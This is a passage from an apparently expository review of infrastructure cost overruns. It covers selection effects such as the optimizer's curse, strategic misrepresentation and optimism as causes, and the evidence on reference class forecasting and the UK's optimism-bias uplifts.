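Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued in 2002 that honest mistakes would make estimates too high as often as too low. Since 86% of the estimates were too low, they rejected ordinary error as the explanation. This reasoning fails if governments chose the projects partly because their estimates were low, since the chosen estimates would then tend to be too low even if every mistake was honest. The same winner's curse affects software companies bidding for a contract.

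Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same effect appears whenever people rank their options by estimated value and take the best. In their simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85, even though the estimates are not biased toward optimism.

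The same thing happens with costs. Suppose a government has ten proposals for a road link and will build the one with the lowest estimate.

- The true costs average £100 million, with a standard deviation of £20 million.
- Each estimate is the true cost plus an independent error, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of £20 million. Both the costs and the errors follow a normal curve.
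- The standard deviation of the estimates is therefore √(20² + 20²), or about £28.3 million.
- The lowest of ten values from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the middle. The lowest estimate is therefore about 100 − 1.54 × 28.3, or £56.5 million.
- Half of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences in cost and half from error, so only half of the gap between £56.5 million and £100 million is real. The chosen road will cost about £78.2 million on average.

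In the example, the average cost is about 38% above the average estimate. This is larger than the average overrun of the 258 transport projects, even though the example involves no optimism, lying or change of plan.

Selection also produces the lopsided pattern that seemed to rule out honest error. With these numbers, the chance that a project will go over budget equals the share of possible estimates higher than its own. For the lowest of ten estimates, that share averages 10/11, so about 91% of the chosen projects would go over budget. The nine rejected proposals would have cost about 2% less than their estimates on average, but nobody builds them, so they never appear in the records.

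The effect depends heavily on the assumptions. The overrun falls to about 16% with three proposals instead of ten, and to about 10% with ten proposals and errors half as large. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the simulated figures in their paper, but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options differ more. If one road really is much cheaper than the others, a government will probably choose it because it is cheaper, not because its cost was underestimated.

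Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested how large an overrun could result from choosing projects using inaccurate estimates. They took the 461 road and rail investments considered for Sweden's 2010 to 2021 plan, treated the stated costs and benefits as true, and added random errors. A computer then picked the 100 projects that seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. The chosen projects went over budget by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%. When the computer picked only one project in ten and the standard deviation was 40%, overruns were almost 40%.

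Those simulated results cover much of the range that other researchers have found in real projects. They don't easily reach the rise of almost 60% that Eliasson later reported for the Swedish planning stages, unless the early estimates were even less certain or competition was stronger than in the simulation. Something else probably added to the costs too.

Selection can explain overruns only if estimated costs influence which projects are chosen. Some studies have found that the ratio of benefits to costs has little or no effect on governments' choices. Eliasson and Fosgerau replied that money is always scarce, so the estimated cost alone almost always matters, and that officials reject many ideas based on rough figures long before anyone publishes an estimate. This seems plausible, but it also means that researchers can't observe much of the selection.

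Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Unfittest*, found that the projects that look best on paper have the highest overruns and the largest shortfalls in benefits, and concluded that the worst projects get built. If planners made only honest errors, the best-looking projects in a competitive choice would still disappoint the most, but they wouldn't be the worst projects. In the example, the chosen road costs £78.2 million, while the average proposal would have cost £100 million. In the Swedish simulation, the chosen projects remained far better than a random selection, even when the estimates were very uncertain.

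Eliasson and Fosgerau refuted Flyvbjerg's argument that a bias in finished projects proves a bias in the estimates. They acknowledged that this did not refute the conclusion that promoters misrepresent costs, and said there was substantial evidence that some do.

### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations make overlapping predictions.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | What researchers have found |
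|---|---|---|
| Honest error from the inside view | Most estimates are too low, and remain so for decades. Estimates match a project without mishaps, so a few projects go far over. | Most estimates are too low in the 258 projects, with no clear improvement. Swedish changes peak near zero and have a long tail. |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Overruns are larger where promoters compete for votes or grants. | Rail projects go over budget by more than roads. Some planners admit to lowering figures. |
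| Changes of scope | Costs grow while the design is changing, and unchanged projects finish near their budgets. | Most growth in the Netherlands and Sweden comes before construction. Few records price each change. |
| Selection | Overruns are larger when more proposals compete and estimates are less certain. Rejected proposals show no underestimates. | Simulations produce overruns of realistic size. Nobody knows what rejected proposals would have cost. |

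The inside view explains the pattern in the Swedish figures well. Eliasson thought that early estimates reflect the most likely cost of a project, which is lower than the average cost when a few projects go very badly. Planners who leave out each unlikely mishap would produce such estimates. The World Bank had noticed the same habit in 1994 and called it the "EGAP principle", for "everything goes according to plan". Estimates at the go-ahead, by contrast, are nearly right. This is evidence against general optimism, although by then planners have a finished design and know the ground, so they have less left to imagine.

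The difference between rail and road overruns could reflect misrepresentation, technical difficulty or selection, and the comparison alone doesn't distinguish between them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues noted that most US highway money goes to the states by formula, while rail lines, bridges and tunnels more often need to win a vote, so promoters of rail have more to gain from a low estimate. But railways and tunnels may also be technically harder to build, which would make honest estimates less certain. Selection would also produce larger overruns for rail if rail projects have to beat more rivals.

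Interviews provide much better evidence of misrepresentation. Martin Wachs interviewed public officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US transit projects. They described having to "cook" forecasts until their superiors were satisfied. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost forecasts and raised the passenger forecasts for a local politician who was competing for a federal grant. When the line later cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician blamed the planner's staff. Some of the people who admitted to low estimates wanted instead to save public money by giving contractors less to spend. In a later British study, a planner said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, who know that a high cost makes national funding less likely.

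These interviews show that some underestimates are deliberate but not how many, and Wachs accepted that most of the evidence was circumstantial. Eliasson found it hard to see why the Swedish Transport Administration would systematically misrepresent costs, since its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. However, outside promoters can push a project into the plan, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include one before anybody has assessed it properly.

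The scope explanation is the hardest to test, although the necessary information should exist. Swedish planning documents at best list what officials added to a project or removed from it, and hardly ever what each change cost. Without those figures, nobody can work out how much of the 60% paid for additions and how much for the original project. Scope also grows for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Eliasson describes municipalities and landowners who know that the government won't cancel a project and demand improvements in return for their cooperation.

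The 2002 paper also rejected optimism as the main cause, arguing that a whole profession would have learned from decades of mistakes. Evidence from other fields weakens this argument. Finance chiefs kept giving ranges that were too narrow after years of surveys, and software developers improved little from feedback on their own work. A planner who retires before the railway they estimated opens gets less feedback than either group. Kahneman and Tversky's theory also predicts that the planning fallacy will persist despite experience.

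Flyvbjerg has since changed his position. The 2018 reply lists overconfidence and the planning fallacy as root causes alongside misrepresentation, and describes self-deception and deliberate deception as complementary. By then the database was about eight times as large, but the pattern in it was much the same. That pattern was used first to reject optimism as the main cause and later to include it among the causes, so the pattern alone is not enough to determine whether optimism causes overruns.

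Large projects usually cost more than was expected when early decisions were made. The average overrun is often between a tenth and a half of the budget, and a few projects go over by several times that. This tendency has lasted for decades in many countries. A government can use these facts to set more realistic budgets without knowing what causes the overruns.

Records of overruns can't identify a psychological cause because a budget and a bill don't show what the estimator believed. The 1987 prospectus for Channel Tunnel investors gave 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, but the tunnel cost 80% more than forecast in real terms. The directors may have believed the 10% figure, or they may have known that a higher one would frighten investors. To tell which, a researcher would need the estimate that people at the company made privately, before anyone had to raise money with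 it. To measure the effect of selecting proposals with low estimates, a researcher would need the same independent team to price every proposal again, including those the government turned down.

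## Tests of forecasts corrected with past outcomes

If moving a forecast towards the outcomes of similar cases makes it more accurate, the forecaster gave those cases too little weight. Researchers can check this on ordinary project records without knowing what the forecaster was thinking, and also learn whether the correction is worth making.

Tests of corrected forecasts are more useful for judging whether a correction works than for finding what caused the errors. Adding 40% to railway budgets can make them more accurate whether the planners believed their low estimates or used them to mislead a minister.

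The choice of correction to test also matters. In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving each estimate part of the way to the class average, which corrects estimates that are too extreme but not a general lean towards optimism. Governments have mostly raised every estimate by the same percentage, which corrects the optimism but not the extremeness.

### The five steps of 1977

Kahneman and Tversky imagined an analyst helping an expert, such as an editor who has to forecast the sales of a book.

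1. The editor chooses a reference class. It could be other books by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. An author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Books of the same type are plentiful but very mixed, so books on the same topic may be the best compromise.
2. The editor estimates the average for the class and how widely sales vary. In the report's example, the average is 4,000 copies.
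3. The editor makes an intuitive estimate for this book, which is 12,000.
4. The editor judges how predictable sales are. One way is to say how often they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts. The editor says 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.
5. The analyst moves the estimate towards the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

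The editor can then accept 8,800, keep the original 12,000 or choose a number in between.

The 0.6 is a measure of how well the editor ranks books, which statisticians call Kendall's tau. The rule for regressive prediction needs the ordinary correlation, and Kahneman and Tversky offered tau as a crude approximation to it. If impressions and sales both follow a normal curve, the matching correlation is sin(90° × 0.6), or about 0.81. The forecast is then about 10,500 copies, so the report's version moves the estimate more than twice as far as it should. (Real book sales include a few huge bestsellers, so 10,500 is also only approximate.)

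Another error may offset this one. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts tend to overestimate how predictable outcomes are, because outcomes seem obvious afterwards and people remember their successful hunches. If the editor would actually pick the better seller only 70% of the time, the correlation is about 0.59 and the forecast is 8,700 copies, almost the same as the report's figure.

The procedure also assumes that the editor hasn't already allowed for uncertainty. The analyst can check this by comparing the share of manuscripts that would have made a stronger impression with the share of books that sell more than 12,000 copies. If the two shares are about equal, the editor has matched sales to the impression, and the correction applies.

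Kahneman and Tversky treated ranges in the same way. The analyst finds the range for the book's class and multiplies its width by √(1 − correlation²), instead of asking for a range for the book itself.

| Correlation between forecasts and outcomes | Width for one case, as a share of the class width |
|---|---|
| .20 | 98% |
| .40 | 92% |
| .60 | 80% |
| .80 | 60% |
| .90 | 44% |

The correlation between predictions and outcomes has to reach about .87 to make the range of likely outcomes half as wide as the range for the whole class. If an expert admits that outcomes are hard to predict but gives a much narrower range than the class has, Kahneman and Tversky advised using a range between the two.

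### A test on software estimates

Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg (2003), in *Software effort estimation by analogy and "regression toward the mean"*, tested the partial move towards the average. Estimators who work from a similar finished job often assume the same output per hour, which is too optimistic if that job went unusually well. The researchers therefore moved the output per hour towards that of more average projects, and moved it further when the estimation method was less accurate. This appeared to improve the estimates on several sets of project data.

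That result concerns a formula, not a person's judgement. They also examined software professionals' own estimates and found that these already allowed for regression to some extent. Students in an experiment also allowed for it, but differed widely in how well they understood the need to. This counts against the strong claim that experts ignore predictability, so applying the full correction to a professional's estimate could overcorrect it.

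### From five steps to one percentage

Reference class forecasting is a simpler method. Researchers collect finished projects of one type, calculate the percentage by which each exceeded its estimate, and rank the overruns. The planner chooses an acceptable risk of an overrun and adds the matching percentage, called an uplift, to the new project's estimate. For an even chance of staying within budget, the uplift is the overrun that half of the past projects exceeded. For a 90% chance, it is the overrun that only a tenth exceeded.

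In *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) cite Flyvbjerg's uplifts for rail projects. Adding 40% to the estimated cost gives an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 68% gives a 90% chance. A line that engineers price at £500 million would therefore get a budget of £700 million or £840 million.

This method leaves out the expert's view of how the project differs from the rest of the class, and therefore the measure of predictability. In effect, it is the 1977 procedure applied to overruns, with predictability set at zero. If nobody can tell in advance which projects will go furthest over budget, the best forecast is the same for all of them, and the range for one project is as wide as the range for the class. Kahneman and Tversky had also suggested forecasting overruns instead of costs, but they expected the expert to add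 useful information about the individual project.

The uplift that gives a project an even chance of staying within budget is the median past overrun, whereas Kahneman and Tversky used the average. The average overrun is usually higher than the median, so a department that adds the median uplift to every project's budget will probably overspend in total, even if half of the projects finish under budget.

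### The official British method

Park (2021) reports in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* that the UK Treasury made reference class forecasting mandatory in 2003 for its own projects above £40 million and transport projects above £5 million. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI wrote guidance for the Department for Transport with a set of uplifts for each type of project.

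The Department for Transport has long combined uplifts with ordinary risk analysis. An earlier version of its rules, *TAG Unit 3.5.9 The Estimation and Treatment of Scheme Costs*, required planners to estimate the expected cost of identified risks and also to add a recommended uplift for optimism.

Recent rules keep this structure. Under the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, planners start with a base cost that includes realistic assumptions about rising prices but no allowance for risk or optimism. They must take an outside view when they set the optimism adjustment, using statistics on similar projects. The department's *TAG* optimism bias workbook provides curves from which promoters can read an uplift. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects produced these curves when it updated the 2004 uplifts.

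Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* contrasts the method with Monte Carlo simulation, the usual way of analysing risk. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain cost, adds the costs up, and repeats this thousands of times to get a range of totals. The consultancy considers this only a "semi outside view", because the project manager still makes assumptions about how much each cost can vary. The simulation also doesn't account for any hazard the manager leaves out.

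Love and colleagues have called the uplift a "contingency on a contingency". Whether it counts the same risk twice depends on the estimates in the reference class. If those estimates included an allowance for risk, the overruns measure how much was still missing, and adding an uplift to a similar estimate is correct. If they left it out, adding the uplift to an estimate that includes an allowance counts some of the risk twice.

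### Accuracy on finished projects

Most tests of reference class forecasting are hindcasts, in which researchers forecast projects that have already finished, using only information that was available beforehand. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared the method with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which forecasts the final cost and date from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time.

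According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Batselier and Vanhoucke tested reference class forecasting on a single construction project, using four reference classes that ranged from construction projects in general to office finishing work. The method beat the other methods only when the class was similar enough to the project. Batselier and Vanhoucke found no evidence that optimism had affected the estimates and attributed the errors to strategic misrepresentation. Cantarelli and colleagues rightly object that ruling out optimism is not evidence of misrepresentation.

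In a larger test by the same research group, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy about which properties make projects similar, then corrected the estimates for 52 real projects. Their conference paper, *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, reports preliminary results as percentage-point improvements in accuracy.

| Properties used to define the class | Gain for time | Gain for cost |
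|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 |
| Average | 4.30 | 2.58 |

The gains are modest, and they grow as more properties are used to define the class, up to five. However, even if each property splits projects into only two groups, five properties make 32 possible classes for 52 projects. A class of one or two projects is a weak basis for a forecast, and the test would be invalid if the class included the project being forecast. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam again reported in the journal version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), that more properties improved accuracy but made the results less reliable.

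Servranckx and colleagues also tried larger uplifts that accounted for how much past errors varied. On average, the resulting forecasts were worse than the original estimates by 6.36 points for time and 4.06 for cost, probably because the uplifts overcorrected. A large safety margin makes a budget less likely to run out, but usually makes it a worse forecast of the project's cost.

The other hindcasts in the review mostly favour the method, with exceptions that show when it helps:

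- Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied 420 public buildings in Turkey. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate method before the design stage, but statistical models did better once detailed estimates were available. This is what one would expect if the record of similar cases matters most when little is known about the present one.
- Fridgeirsson studied 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no clear reason to adopt the method, because the roads authority's estimates were already good enough.
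- Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic found that adding the method to a fixed safety margin improved forecasts for an Australian roads authority. An analysis of each project's particular risks was more accurate still, but the sample was small.
- Lordan-Perret and colleagues tested it on the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants. Traditional methods sometimes did better at moderate levels of confidence, and reference class forecasting did better when planners wanted to be very sure of staying within budget.

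Bordley came closest to the original 1977 idea, using the reference class as a starting belief and updating it with a forecast from a model of the particular project. In simulated decisions, the combination had smaller errors than either forecast alone. If that holds for real projects, the flat uplift ignores useful information about the particular project.

Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck (2012), in *Planning for the planning fallacy*, found a contrast like the one between Turkey and Iceland in data on about 4,000 British and American projects from two sources. Practically every project from one source went over budget. Cost and time were underestimated little or not at all in the projects from the other source, and an uplift based on the first source would have made their estimates much worse.

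### Britain after the uplifts

A hindcast can't show what happens when planners know that somebody will raise their estimates. Park therefore examined the real budgets of 39 large British transport projects approved after the 2003 rule, and found an average overrun of 5%. Before the rule, a Treasury review of 50 large public projects had found that capital costs exceeded estimates by 38% on average.

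Park also collected data on 68 large American transport projects, whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation. British budgets were meant to have a 50% chance of being enough, and American budgets a 70% chance.

| | British projects | American projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 39 | 68 |
| Average overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 40 | 27 |
| Finished within budget | 62% | 53% |
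| Target | 50% | 70% |

The British budgets were slightly more generous than intended, but with 39 projects, at least this many would stay within budget about one time in ten even if each had a 50% chance of doing so. The American budgets clearly missed their target. To compare the averages fairly, Park raised the British budgets to the level that should be enough 70% of the time, which turned the average overrun of 5.3% into an underrun of 4.7%. The difference from the American average is significant in a one-sided test (p = .03), but a two-sided test gives about .06.

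The 38% and 5% figures come from different groups of projects. The earlier figure covers public procurement in general, while 35 of the 39 later projects are roads, which tend to have smaller overruns than railways or tunnels. Park's baseline was also the budget at construction approval, after design was complete. Swedish and Dutch projects finish close to their budgets when researchers measure from about that point, so the British projects might have done fairly well without an uplift.

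A rough calculation suggests that the uplift reduced cost overruns by about as much as expected. The 167 roads in the 2002 international study went over their estimates by 20.4% on average, and the British uplift for an even chance of overrun on a road project was 15%. Raising every estimate by 15% would have cut that average overrun to 4.7%, since 1.204 ÷ 1.15 = 1.047. The British roads in Park's sample also went over by 4.7% on average. The exact match must be partly luck, but if the comparison is fair, planners were still underestimating road costs by about as much as before, and the uplift covered most of the shortfall.

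The scatter supports this reading. The standard deviation of the British overruns was 40 percentage points, no smaller than in the 2002 study, and one project cost 176% more than its budget. A flat uplift moves the middle of the distribution, but it raises accurate and inaccurate estimates by the same percentage.

Park saw the results as settling a disagreement between Flyvbjerg and Kahneman. Flyvbjerg had written in 2006 that the method had little potential where political pressure was the main reason for low estimates, because people who want a low figure won't welcome a correction. Kahneman told Park that the method should work against both honest and deliberate errors, as long as an independent body does the checking, because it relies directly on past results. The British figures are compatible with Kahneman's view, but they don't measure how many of the estimates were deliberately low,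 so they can't show that the method overcame misrepresentation.

In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, Themsen (2019) followed a Danish public project costing billions of kroner and found that reference class forecasting did not make its cost estimates more accurate. According to Cantarelli and colleagues' summary, Themsen's explanation is that both the original and the corrected estimates come out of the same dealings among many people with their own interests. One project can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to take Kahneman's condition about independent checking seriously.

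### Teaching people to look at past cases

The same correction can be tried on individuals. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked 322 participants in two studies how many days before or after their own predictions they usually finished projects. On average, they believed they finished slightly late, but this awareness did not make their predictions for a current project less optimistic. However, even a full correction for the lateness they reported would have been small.

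In four further studies with 1,425 participants, Friesdorf had people use reference class forecasting for their own projects. They recalled relevant past projects and how long those had taken, and some also recalled how much later they had finished than they first expected. Students in the 1994 experiment on linking past to present had instead recalled how close they came to their deadlines, but someone can meet every deadline and still finish later than predicted. The procedure made predictions less optimistic in three of the four studies. In the last study, predictions also followed past completion times more closely among people who used the procedure than among those who didn't.

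Knowing past outcomes therefore seems to help little unless people also use them step by step to make the forecast. This agrees with Kahneman and Tversky's expectation that procedures would work better than warnings. The evidence is inconsistent, since one of four studies found no benefit. The past outcomes also came from people's memories, which may be wrong.

Forecasting tournaments offer a test with clearer outcomes. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, studied training given to some of the forecasters in the geopolitical tournaments that Moore and colleagues also analysed. The training took less than an hour and taught forecasters to look for comparison classes before considering the details of a case. Over four years, it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters, as measured by the Brier score (the average squared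 gap between the stated probability and what happened). Because the training also covered several other habits, we can't tell from the result how much of the gain came from comparison classes.

Researchers have also tried giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the present one. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer call this similarity-based forecasting, and in their experiments, it beat regression models, according to Cantarelli and colleagues. The method keeps some of the expert's knowledge of the case, but it also lets the expert bias the forecast in a new way, by judging the successful projects to be the similar ones.

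### Choosing the class

Most of the difficulty is in the first of the five steps, choosing the reference class. An underground railway, for example, is both a rail project and a tunnel. In the 2002 study, the average cost overrun was 44.7% for rail and 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, so the forecast for a line estimated at £1 billion is £109 million lower if it is classed as a tunnel. This gives a promoter who wants a low figure a reason to choose that class.

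Some projects have few precedents. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan propose comparing one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Private companies may also refuse to publish their overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues note that managers must use judgement to decide which past projects are comparable, and they list as an open question how much managers' choices would differ.

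Forecasters can also choose a reference class by testing possible groupings against past outcomes. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) builds a separate group of similar companies for each company whose sales it forecasts, and favors the groupings whose forecast distributions most closely matched the actual outcomes. This method needs many outcomes to check against. It is therefore easier to apply to listed companies, which report sales every year, than to projects such as tram lines, which a city may build once in a generation.

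Small reference classes are especially poor guides to extreme outcomes. For example, the longest of seven remembered school projects is a poor upper limit for how long the eighth will take. Where overruns follow a power law, the next record overrun may be far larger than the last.

Budgeting for the worst cases would require uplifts of 200% or 300%, which few governments would pay. Flyvbjerg and Gardner suggest working to prevent the causes of extreme overruns instead. Cantarelli and colleagues think this is sensible but that nobody knows how much a given amount of prevention should reduce the uplift, so the final figure again depends on judgement.

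### What planners and contractors do with an uplift

A planner who knows that an estimate will be raised can lower it first. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues give the example of contractors who underestimate by 20% because they expect a 25% uplift, so the two cancel exactly (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Such projects later enter the reference class with larger overruns, which raises the next uplift and gives planners a reason to cut their estimates further. The British road figures suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, since overruns after the uplifts would then have been larger.

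The opposite problem is that people spend whatever the budget allows. Once an uplifted budget is public, contractors may ask for more, and other interested groups may press for additions to the project. An accuracy test can't detect this, because a project that spends its whole uplift on extras finishes exactly on forecast and gets a perfect score. The typical project in Park's British sample finished about 5% under budget, so planners didn't always spend all the money, but they may still have spent more than they would have with a smaller budget. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok recommend keeping the extra money where the project manager can't easily draw on it and releasing it only when a real risk occurs.

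Sponsors may also refuse to pay the uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that a politician could easily persuade a treasury to raise a finished estimate from $1 billion to $1.68 billion. They suspect that the usual compromise, an uplift of perhaps 20% or 30%, could be too small to cover a typical rail overrun but large enough to weaken cost control.

Even an accurate uplift does not necessarily improve decisions. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan applied reference class forecasting to 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank had financed between 1975 and 2015. Using it at the start would have stopped some projects whose costs turned out to exceed their benefits, but also some that proved worthwhile, and the projects' overall economic performance would not have improved. A flat uplift raises every dam's estimated cost by the same proportion, so it makes approval harder without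 showing which dams are worth building.
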